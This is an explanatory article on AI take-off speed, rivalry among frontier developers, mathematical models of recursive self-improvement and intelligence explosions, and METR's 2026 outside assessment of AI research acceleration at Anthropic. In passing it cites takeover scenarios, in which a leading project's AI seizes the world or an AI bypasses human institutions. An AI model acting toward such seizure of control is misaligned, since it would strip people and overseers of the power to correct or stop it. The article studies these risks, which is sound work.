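# Take-off speed and competition among AI developers

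## What take-off speed is and why it matters to rivals

Take-off is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability at important work to far beyond it. Take-off speed is how long that period lasts in calendar time, and writers have considered everything from minutes to centuries. Speed matters to competitors because it determines how much improvement a given delay represents. A rival six months behind at a steady pace lacks half a year's worth of improvement, but if progress runs ten times as fast, the same delay represents what would have taken five years at that pace.

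The developer or country with the most capable AI is the leader, and any rival behind it is a follower. The example involves both the time lead, which is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present level, and the capability gap, which is how much better the leader's system is at a given moment. When progress speeds up, the time lead can shrink while the capability gap grows.

### Who builds frontier AI, and with what

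As of December 2026, the strongest models available to the public come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Other companies share their ambitions. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) names Meta and the Chinese firm Alibaba among those explicitly aiming to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain.

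A frontier model is one at the limit of what AI can currently do. To build one, a developer needs algorithms (the methods by which a model learns), data for it to learn from, staff to design and run the work, and compute (computing hardware and the calculations it performs). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that one training run can take three months or more, and that the leading companies employ thousands of researchers and are investing more, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. It also reports that internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028, so in fields such as mathematics and coding, developers now let models attempt problems with checkable answers and learn from the attempts that succeed.

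Research labour is the input to AI development that AI can most directly supply. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build even better ones. If this loop makes progress dramatically faster, the result is an intelligence explosion, which Chan and colleagues describe as the compression of years of advances into months or less. The quickest version would be a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms drive progress while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. An improved system can be used for research immediately, while better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

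In that paper, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and their co-authors estimate that the compute available to one frontier developer today could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, provided that AI reaches expert level at research and costs about as much to run as it does now. The estimate depends heavily on those conditions. The AI researchers would also need compute for their experiments, and adding more researchers does not produce more chips.

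### What counts as fast

"Fast" and "slow" take-off have no agreed meaning. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. By his definition, a slow take-off lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days, according to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*.

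The AI researcher Paul Christiano instead defines take-off speed by the growth of the world economy. His 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* counts a take-off as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even a "slow" take-off would therefore be fast in the ordinary sense. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later went through the essay passage by passage in a published exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021).

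Suppose AI takes two years to go from human level to superintelligence, and weaker systems have already caused the world economy to double in four years. This take-off is moderate on Bostrom's scale and slow by Christiano's test. Without the earlier doubling, perhaps because the weaker systems were never used outside the laboratory, it would still be moderate on Bostrom's scale but fast by Christiano's test.

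Yudkowsky rejects economic growth as a measure of take-off speed. On his main forecast, growth stays at about 5% a year until an AI system strong enough to bypass human institutions appears, and then everything ends at once. He argues that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day does little good if design wasn't what delayed it. His objection matters to rivals even if his forecast is wrong, because a leader could pull well ahead before the effects appeared in national accounts. Developers use their new systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation of research could happen without outsiders seeing it.

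Continuity is also distinct from speed. Progress is continuous if it contains no sudden jump from one level of ability to a much higher one, and continuous progress can still be extremely quick.

### Where the question came from

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good described a feedback loop in machine design. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again, until human intelligence was left far behind. Good concluded that this machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make" (quoted in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*). His argument gives a reason to expect acceleration, but it doesn't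 specify how fast it would be or whether one builder or many would benefit.

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated that second question in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and the transcript of an in-person debate from 2011 ("foom" is their word for very rapid self-improvement). In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky defended the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would come to dominate a larger share of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had, and Hanson opposed it.

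Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team adds some private insights to published research and builds an AI able to reprogram itself, and the intelligence explosion happens in that one place. He argued that past growth rates are a poor guide to what would follow, because an AI that rewrites its own code would improve its own ability to improve, which has almost never happened before. Evolution produced cats and butterflies, which did not redesign evolution, and human brains produced science, which has barely changed the brain's design. He added that the AI projects of the day borrowed little from one another, like species, which share genes only among their own members.

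Hanson began his reply with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to keep improving its own tools in private until it can take over most industries. He then gave a real example that came close to this. In 1962 the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones come from a big community of builders and users.

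Hanson read the longer record the same way. The first humans displaced their competitors outright. Farming spread about equally through farmers taking over land and through their neighbours copying or interbreeding with them. Edinburgh, an early home of the Industrial Revolution, gained some advantage but did not take over the world. Hanson attributed this decline in the leaders' advantage mainly to information leaking more easily. His list of what determines the gap between competitors is still useful. The best pull away when earlier wins help with later ones or when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and the field stays close when firms need one another's inputs, share standards and can see what the others are doing.

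Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added one he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood it, and that he did not see why AI projects should build up more advantage than human teams of toolmakers. Much of the later argument depends on that exchange. The idea of a small team in a basement now looks much less plausible, since no such team could pay for the projects that Chan and colleagues describe. Recursivity is still plausible, because a large company can use its own AI systems in its research just as well as a small one can, and with far more compute.

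*Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes Bostrom's 2014 definition of a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, in technology and otherwise, big enough to bring its holder "complete world domination". Take-off speed affects whether one project can gain such a lead. If the passage to superintelligence takes days, a project a few months ahead finishes before the next one starts, whereas a passage lasting decades gives followers time to learn, copy and form alliances. In a comment on Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group post about Bostrom's chapter, Christiano agreed that very rapid change could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone else. Short of that, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Even a team with a billion dollars that became 10,000 times as productive would hold only a modest fraction of world output.

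By 2018 Christiano had taken over from Hanson as the chief advocate of gradual progress. *Takeoff Speeds* argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and that the slightly worse one will already have nearly as large an effect on growth and military power. The most powerful systems would therefore arrive in a world that earlier systems had transformed. The claim about the slightly worse AI's effect is the important one for competitors, because if a system just behind the best can do almost as much, a developer just behind the leader has almost as much power.

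In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly weaker version of a technology comes first, but disputes that it will be almost as useful, because effects often depend on thresholds. An almost-critical nuclear pile existed about an hour before the first critical one and was of little use as a source of power. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, contained few new ideas and still broke the trend in playing strength. Chimpanzees have most of what goes into a human brain but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the planet. Christiano had already answered the chimpanzee example in his essay, arguing that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers select for little else, so usefulness should increase more smoothly in AI. AlphaGo is harder to explain this way because its developers were trying to win at Go, though one board game is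 weak evidence about a whole economy. The two camps are also closer than their labels suggest, since Christiano still gave a fast take-off about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### Two predictions about the race

This history has led to two predictions that cannot both be right about the same race. The first is that faster progress turns a small lead into dominance. Amadori and colleagues call this the dominance doctrine and set out its logic without endorsing it. Once AI systems do most AI research, a developer's pace of progress depends on the quality of its best systems. The leader has better systems, so it improves faster, and the gap grows at an increasing rate. First-mover advantage, the extra benefit of reaching a goal before rivals do, becomes close to total. Companies have found the idea attractive. Anthropic, for example,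 told investors in a pitch deck that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The plural "companies" suggests a closed group at the front more than a single winner.

In the second prediction, rivals share or copy most progress and stay close to the leader. Diffusion is the spread of ideas, models and skills from the developer that made them to others. It happens when researchers publish or change jobs, and also through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, summarises the case for this prediction before disputing it: one project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined, other projects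 will always be only slightly weaker, and coalitions will form against the leader.

The dispute is about whether copying would speed up along with everything else. If progress becomes ten times faster, followers must match each of the leader's advances in a tenth of the time to keep the capability gap from growing. Kokotajlo doubts that leaks and spying would speed up that much, because people and their institutions would be much the same as before, but is not very confident about this. Followers with good AI of their own might also copy faster.

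### Models, companies and states

Both predictions can also come true at once, in different races. Models compete on ability and price, and a model can lose first place while its maker keeps a stronger one unreleased. Companies compete for researchers, chips, money and customers. States compete for security and economic weight, and one state may be home to several leading companies. If three American companies were nearly level and Chinese developers fell well behind all three, the race between companies would be close but the race between states would be lopsided.

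The stakes also differ between states and companies, and a state that expects to fall behind has options that a company expecting to lose customers does not. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give a decisive economic and military advantage, and he is writing about the United States and China. Chan and colleagues think a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and that rivals who foresaw this might threaten or take preemptive action.

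All of this assumes that whoever builds the winning system stays in control of it. This assumption separates the dominance doctrine from what Amadori and colleagues call the extinction doctrine. Kokotajlo worries more that the leading project's own AI will seize the world than that a human group will.

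## How AI that does AI research could speed up progress

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about recursive self-improvement mostly by comparing AI with evolution, farming and industry. Later writers have put the idea into equations, which can be used to work out how strong the feedback must be for progress to keep accelerating, and what could hold it back.

### Once round the loop

The loop starts when an AI system proposes a change that might make its successor better or cheaper, such as a new training method or more efficient code. According to *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic gave a group of AI agents (models that work through many steps on their own) an open problem in AI safety in April 2026, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. Results were scored by how much they closed the gap between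 what the weak supervisor could do alone and what the strong model could do after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

Experiments are the next step. Anthropic asks every model it releases to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

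The developer then trains a successor that includes the changes that worked. Training is often the slowest step, because a frontier training run takes months. If the successor does better research than the old system, it takes over the work and the loop repeats.

A successor that needs less compute to run also helps, even if it is no more capable, because the same chips can run more copies of it. Chan and colleagues base their estimate of millions of expert-level AI researchers on the compute of OpenAI alone, which is enough to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). In one set of research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be about ten times higher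 or lower. If each task needed half as many tokens or half as much compute, the same chips would supply 40 million. At the current pace of efficiency improvements, a fully automated workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

People still do part of the work at every step. Anthropic says its staff still have better judgement than AI about what is worth working on, which findings to believe and when to give up on an idea. It also says that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't check code as quickly as AI writes it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses the term "operational closure" for the share of potential gains that survives testing and integration and reaches the next system. A laboratory with many human reviewers can have higher closure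 than a fully automated one if it puts good ideas to use efficiently and most of the automated laboratory's output fails.

### The growth equation

Let A stand for how good AI systems are, on some scale, and dA/dt for the rate at which A is rising. The simplest way to describe the loop is to make that rate depend on A itself:

dA/dt = kA^r

The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r determines how strongly present ability feeds back into further progress. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) explains that the curve takes one of three broad shapes.

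When r equals 1, doubling A doubles the rate of progress. A therefore grows exponentially, and each doubling takes the same time.

When r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the rate, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. A keeps growing, but more slowly than exponentially. At r = 1/2, A eventually grows with the square of time, and at r = 0 it grows linearly.

When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose r is 2 and the first doubling takes a year. The second takes six months, the third takes three months, and the total never exceeds two years however many doublings follow. A therefore passes every finite level within that time, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

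Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity of this kind to become infinite. Something would stop the growth first, perhaps a physical limit or a shortage of data. The equation could still describe the growth before that point well, just as an exponential curve can describe a growing population until food starts to run out.

### Where the exponent comes from

To say anything about the size of r, most recent models borrow from the economics of innovation. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for how research turns into better technology:

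dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is now the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for crowding. Ord takes it to be at most 1 because two teams may duplicate each other's work and large groups are hard to coordinate. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If β is above zero and the number of researchers is fixed, percentage growth slows. Jones attributed the steady growth of the past to the steady increase in the number of researchers.

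Automation changes what L means. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour depends on how much compute runs the AI researchers and how efficiently they use it. Call the compute C, and let A measure efficiency, meaning the research work that each unit of compute delivers. Then L = CA, and putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

A higher A now means a larger workforce, which speeds up research, but it also means that the remaining ideas are harder to find. If compute stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant, like k in the first equation, and the exponent r equals 1 + λ − β. When λ exceeds β, the extra labour outweighs the extra difficulty, so r exceeds 1 and growth is faster than exponential.

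Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δC^λ A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A multiplies that rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, that factor is 2^(−0.2) ≈ 0.87, so each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before. If β is 0.8 instead, the factor is 2^(0.2) ≈ 1.15, so each doubling takes about 15% more time.

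These small percentages compound over many doublings. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings at a steady pace take five years and multiply A by about a thousand. With β at 0.4, the ten doublings take just under three years, and the eleventh takes six weeks. With β at 0.8, they take ten years, and the eleventh takes another two years.

### Estimating the returns to software research

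*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) is the best-known attempt to find out which case applies to AI. Eth and Davidson imagine a system that can do every task in AI research, and assume that the stock of chips stays fixed from the moment it arrives.

Their illustration begins with one AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the second doubling requires six papers and the third requires eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the number of papers rises only from two to three and then to 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If this pattern continued without limit, it would reach a singularity after eight months. The dividing line between the two cases is when each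 doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last, so that every doubling takes two months.

For real software, Eth and Davidson ask how many times AI software doubles in capacity each time the total research effort behind it doubles. They write r for this number, but it is not the exponent r in the growth equation. "Returns ratio" is a safer name. In Jones's terms it equals λ/β, as Chan and colleagues show, whereas the exponent is 1 + λ − β. The two numbers pass 1 together but otherwise usually differ:

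| λ | β | Exponent r (1 + λ − β) | Returns ratio (λ/β) | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 13% less |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 15% more |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 3 | 37% less |
| 1 | 1.43 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 35% more |

Estimating the returns ratio requires measuring how fast software improves and how fast research effort grows. Image recognition has some of the best data. The research group Epoch AI found that the compute needed to train an image recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Using the number of people publishing in the field as a proxy for research effort, it estimated a returns ratio of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for the amount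 of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures. Most of the estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, which might raise the ratio by up to a factor of two. The estimates also don't fully capture new abilities, which could plausibly double the ratio again. These adjustments give a best guess of about 1 to 4. But researchers made the historical improvements while they had growing amounts of compute for experiments, so Eth and Davidson lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 for the case where the number of chips stays fixed.

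The final range spans the threshold and depends heavily on judgement. Each of those possible doublings is larger than the gap between the measured 1.4 and the threshold of 1. Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that the chips stay fixed and that society does nothing to prevent it.

Their estimate of the first speed-up doesn't depend on the returns ratio. AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months, a figure they get by taking the midpoint between estimates of eight months for training and four months for running the software. With millions of automated researchers, they think the doubling time might fall to a month or two, which they call a ballpark figure.

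The pace after that does depend on the ratio. If the ratio is 3 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If it is 0.7, those four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even this "fizzle" improves software about 30-fold in just under a year, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to the present yearly gain from software and hardware together. This progress would also start from systems that could already do all AI research, so a developer could gain a great deal in the first year without an intelligence explosion.

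Newer estimates are somewhat above the threshold of 1 but no more certain than earlier ones. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill found central returns ratios between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, but the 90% range for two of them includes values below 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

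Chan and colleagues use these results to calculate how quickly fully automated research could accelerate. They average the estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes each doubling about 24% shorter than the last. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

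The calculation uses a surprisingly high λ of 1.40, which would mean that twice as many researchers make progress more than 2.6 times as fast. λ can't be that high if crowding keeps it at or below 1, as in Ord's account. The returns ratio determines whether progress accelerates but not how quickly, so if λ were 0.6 and the ratio stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years instead of one and a half.

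Chan and colleagues also give reasons why the true ratio might be lower or higher than these estimates. It might be lower because some software ideas help only with a lot of compute. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones, so some of the progress credited to research may come from having more chips. The ratio might be higher because the models may understate the value of smarter researchers. Even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use data from four AI laboratories to try to estimate how far labour can replace compute.

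### The time each loop takes

The discussion so far has assumed that every improvement feeds back into research immediately. In reality, a developer first has to finish the experiments, train the successor and put it to work. Ord calls the length of this cycle the "generation time", and in August 2026 he showed that it changes the mathematics.

Suppose each trip around the loop takes exactly three months and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 in fifteen months. A is still finite on every date, because only a limited number of trips fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. In the smooth version of the same equation, where improvements feed back continuously, A becomes infinite after three months, when a real developer would have just completed its first trip.

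A finite-time singularity is impossible if the generation time is fixed, however large each improvement is, or if it shrinks but never falls below some minimum. Ord proves that a singularity requires both that the improvements add up to infinity and that the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period.

The first requirement is met only if the loops shorten fast enough for their total length to be finite. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit, so there is no singularity, even though the loops become arbitrarily short. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total is two years, and even adding the same small amount to A in each loop is enough for a singularity.

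The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a process of this second kind in 1985. Computing speeds had been doubling at regular intervals. If AI took over the work of improving computers, each doubling in computing speed would also double the speed of the researchers. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year and the third half a year. All the doublings together would take four years, after which computing speed would be infinite.

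Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because factories need that long to make and install new chips. The first four doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, as before, but every later doubling also takes 3 months. By the end of the fourth year there have been five doublings, and computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. A year later there have been nine, and computers are 512 times as fast. Speed continues to grow 16-fold every year. This is steady exponential growth, with eight times as many doublings a year as at the beginning.

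If the floor on doubling time were one week instead of three months, there would be about 60 doublings by the end of the fifth year instead of nine, unless some other limit stopped the process first, as one surely would. Neither case contains a singularity, but it seems that companies and governments could follow events as they happened only with the three-month floor.

Ord points out that the improvement loops in AI research vary greatly in length. An AI can rewrite its own scaffold (the software around a model that lets it use tools and plan its work) in seconds, but developing a better method for the main training run takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. The quick loops affect only a small part of what makes a good research system, so he expects their gains to run out unless the slower parts improve too.

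Eth and Davidson are more optimistic about shortening the training run. A developer could use part of each efficiency gain to finish sooner and the rest to train a more powerful model. If the first run took two months and each one took 10% less time than the last, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. But using gains for speed leaves less for ability, and as Ord notes, Eth and Davidson don't suggest that such a series could continue forever. They conclude that training time would probably delay a software intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. This is compatible with Ord's result, because years of progress could be compressed into months without a singularity.

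Burtsev found a similar limit with a separate model in which improvements take time to feed back into research. The model has a reproduction number, similar to an epidemic's, that compares the extra research productivity each gain creates with the extra difficulty of the next step. When this number is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. If it is 2 and an improvement takes six months to produce a better research system, the extra progress from that improvement can double at most once every six months, however much research effort the developer adds.

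Generation time therefore matters to rivals even without an explosion. Two developers might start level and have equally good ideas, so that each improves its systems by 50% per loop. If one needs four months per loop and the other six, then after two years the faster developer's systems will be about 11 times better than at the start, and the slower developer's about five times better.

Ord thinks a plausible explosion would go through several phases. Progress would start at the steady pace of human researchers. As AI took over more of the work, the loops would shorten and the growth rate would climb. Once the loops couldn't get any shorter, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, then level off as the systems approached some limit. He doesn't find this reassuring, because running today's progress ten times as fast, with no change in the shape of the curve, would produce a decade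 of advances every year.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models measure efficiency, not intelligence. When A is the research done per unit of compute, a rise in A means more or faster copies of the same researcher. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" and says nobody using this approach has yet modelled an actual intelligence explosion. He regards the efficiency version as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on becoming smarter whenever that was more productive. But greater efficiency may not produce every kind of ability. Even unlimited compute might not make AI good at work whose results a computer can't check.

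There is also no agreed scale for intelligence, and the choice of scale affects the shape of the curve. Chess programs have improved in a roughly straight line on the usual Elo rating, as Ord notes, but the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Some measures can even become infinite while the system's abilities stay limited. If A is the average time a system works on a kind of task before making a mistake, A becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes on that kind of task, but the system could still be unable to do anything harder.

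In the simple equation, the difficulty of research also rises smoothly forever. In Burtsev's model, it rises sharply as a given approach to AI nears its limits, which eventually ends any self-amplification, though a new design could start another round. Burtsev varied the strength of feedback in the model and compared how long AI took to get from a human-level threshold to a superintelligence threshold. This took 72 years without feedback and less than six months with the strongest feedback. The thresholds and feedback strengths are illustrative, so the result is not a forecast, but it shows how much of the disagreement about take-off speed could come from the strength of feedback alone, which nobody has measured directly.

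*Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), published by the research organisation METR, identifies much the same gap. In it, two METR researchers discuss a paper they wrote with seven other economists, and say the most uncertain link is how much an increase in AI capability speeds up the search for better algorithms. They say an acceleration could fizzle out if there is too little data, if there is too little compute to train, run or test models, or if the improvements help only with AI research or with particular algorithms. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also describe their numerical estimates as very loose.

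Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* adds some of the missing pieces: the size of the initial speed-up, the distance to the limits of software and the diminishing returns from adding more researchers in parallel. Tasks that resist automation are harder to include because there is little evidence about which tasks these will be. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested equations like Jones's on growth of a few percent a year, which is far slower than growth in an intelligence explosion would be.

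Developers may not be able to tell which path they are on. In Burtsev's model, a research system can become self-amplifying before the acceleration is visible, and progress can be fast without being self-amplifying. Ord similarly argues that if a measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, its growth would be faster than exponential but would not be evidence of a coming singularity. He suggests that governments might require frontier developers to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the later training on checkable tasks.

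## How fast progress is now and what forecasters expect

Until recently, most of the evidence that AI speeds up AI research came from the companies that build it. Starting in August 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far that the self-improvement loop has started. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that is easy to check, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests.

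### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The measurement that METR could publish uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one number. METR found that this number has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old pace, the past year's gains would have taken about two years. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3, both outside that interval, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

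Much of the evidence comes from unreleased models. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that one of them, Mythos, had jumped ahead while the underlying pace stayed the same.

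METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It credits AI with perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though it calls that number very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly helps human researchers and rarely makes major contributions alone. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out that the speed-up began at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help, which is consistent with AI having contributed.

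Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but it depends on their cooperation. Critics doubt that an organisation in that position can act as a check on Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

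The public evidence can be interpreted in other ways. Toby Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump reduces the speed-up to about 1.4. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR did not rely mainly on the test scores, which are just the part of the evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish. 80,000 Hours reports both views. Ord's objection weakens the public case, but almost nobody can see the evidence that Shlegeris's reply depends on.

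METR's alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including models from all developers gives 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic spent part of the year catching up with its rivals, since a developer that is behind can improve quickly without having found a faster way to extend the frontier. Another is that Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

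### What the companies report

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. According to 80,000 Hours, the share of research that Claude did from end to end rose from close to zero earlier in the year to about a quarter by August, though people still supervised that work. The figure measures Claude's share of the work rather than the speed of research. A developer could automate a quarter of its tasks but speed up its research overall by much less if the remaining tasks limit the pace.

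Anthropic's code figures raise a similar problem. Its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. In a July note from METR (2026), Thomas Kwa tries to work out what this means for research, but he stresses that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

Suppose researchers spent half their time on code before AI could help. In a standard economic model, extra code can partly make up for a shortage of everything else, and total output rises with the square root of the amount of code. Eight times as much code then gives about 2.8 times as much output. The gain is smaller if the new code is less useful than the old, and one reader of the note suggested that staff might be testing more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

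The opposite assumption for the same example is that code is useless without a matching amount of other work. Even if coding became instantaneous, researchers could then only double the time they spent on other work, so they could use only twice as much code. An eightfold increase therefore means either that code can replace some of the other work or that much of the new code adds little.

Staff estimates are higher still, and less reliable. In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and one person's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff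 survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a twelvefold gain is less absurd than it sounds. Progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms. If each had supplied half of the old growth, and compute kept growing at the same rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes about nine times as much labour.

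Cotra's own range is four to nine times. She raises it to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. But the result depends heavily on the starting figure. With Ord's 1.4 instead of 2, and the same arithmetic, algorithms would have to improve 1.8 times as fast and labour would have to rise only about threefold, before any allowance for ideas becoming harder to find.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". As Cotra describes it, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR found that the company's private figures gave a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)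 agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market launch that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from its next models and on its overall pace.

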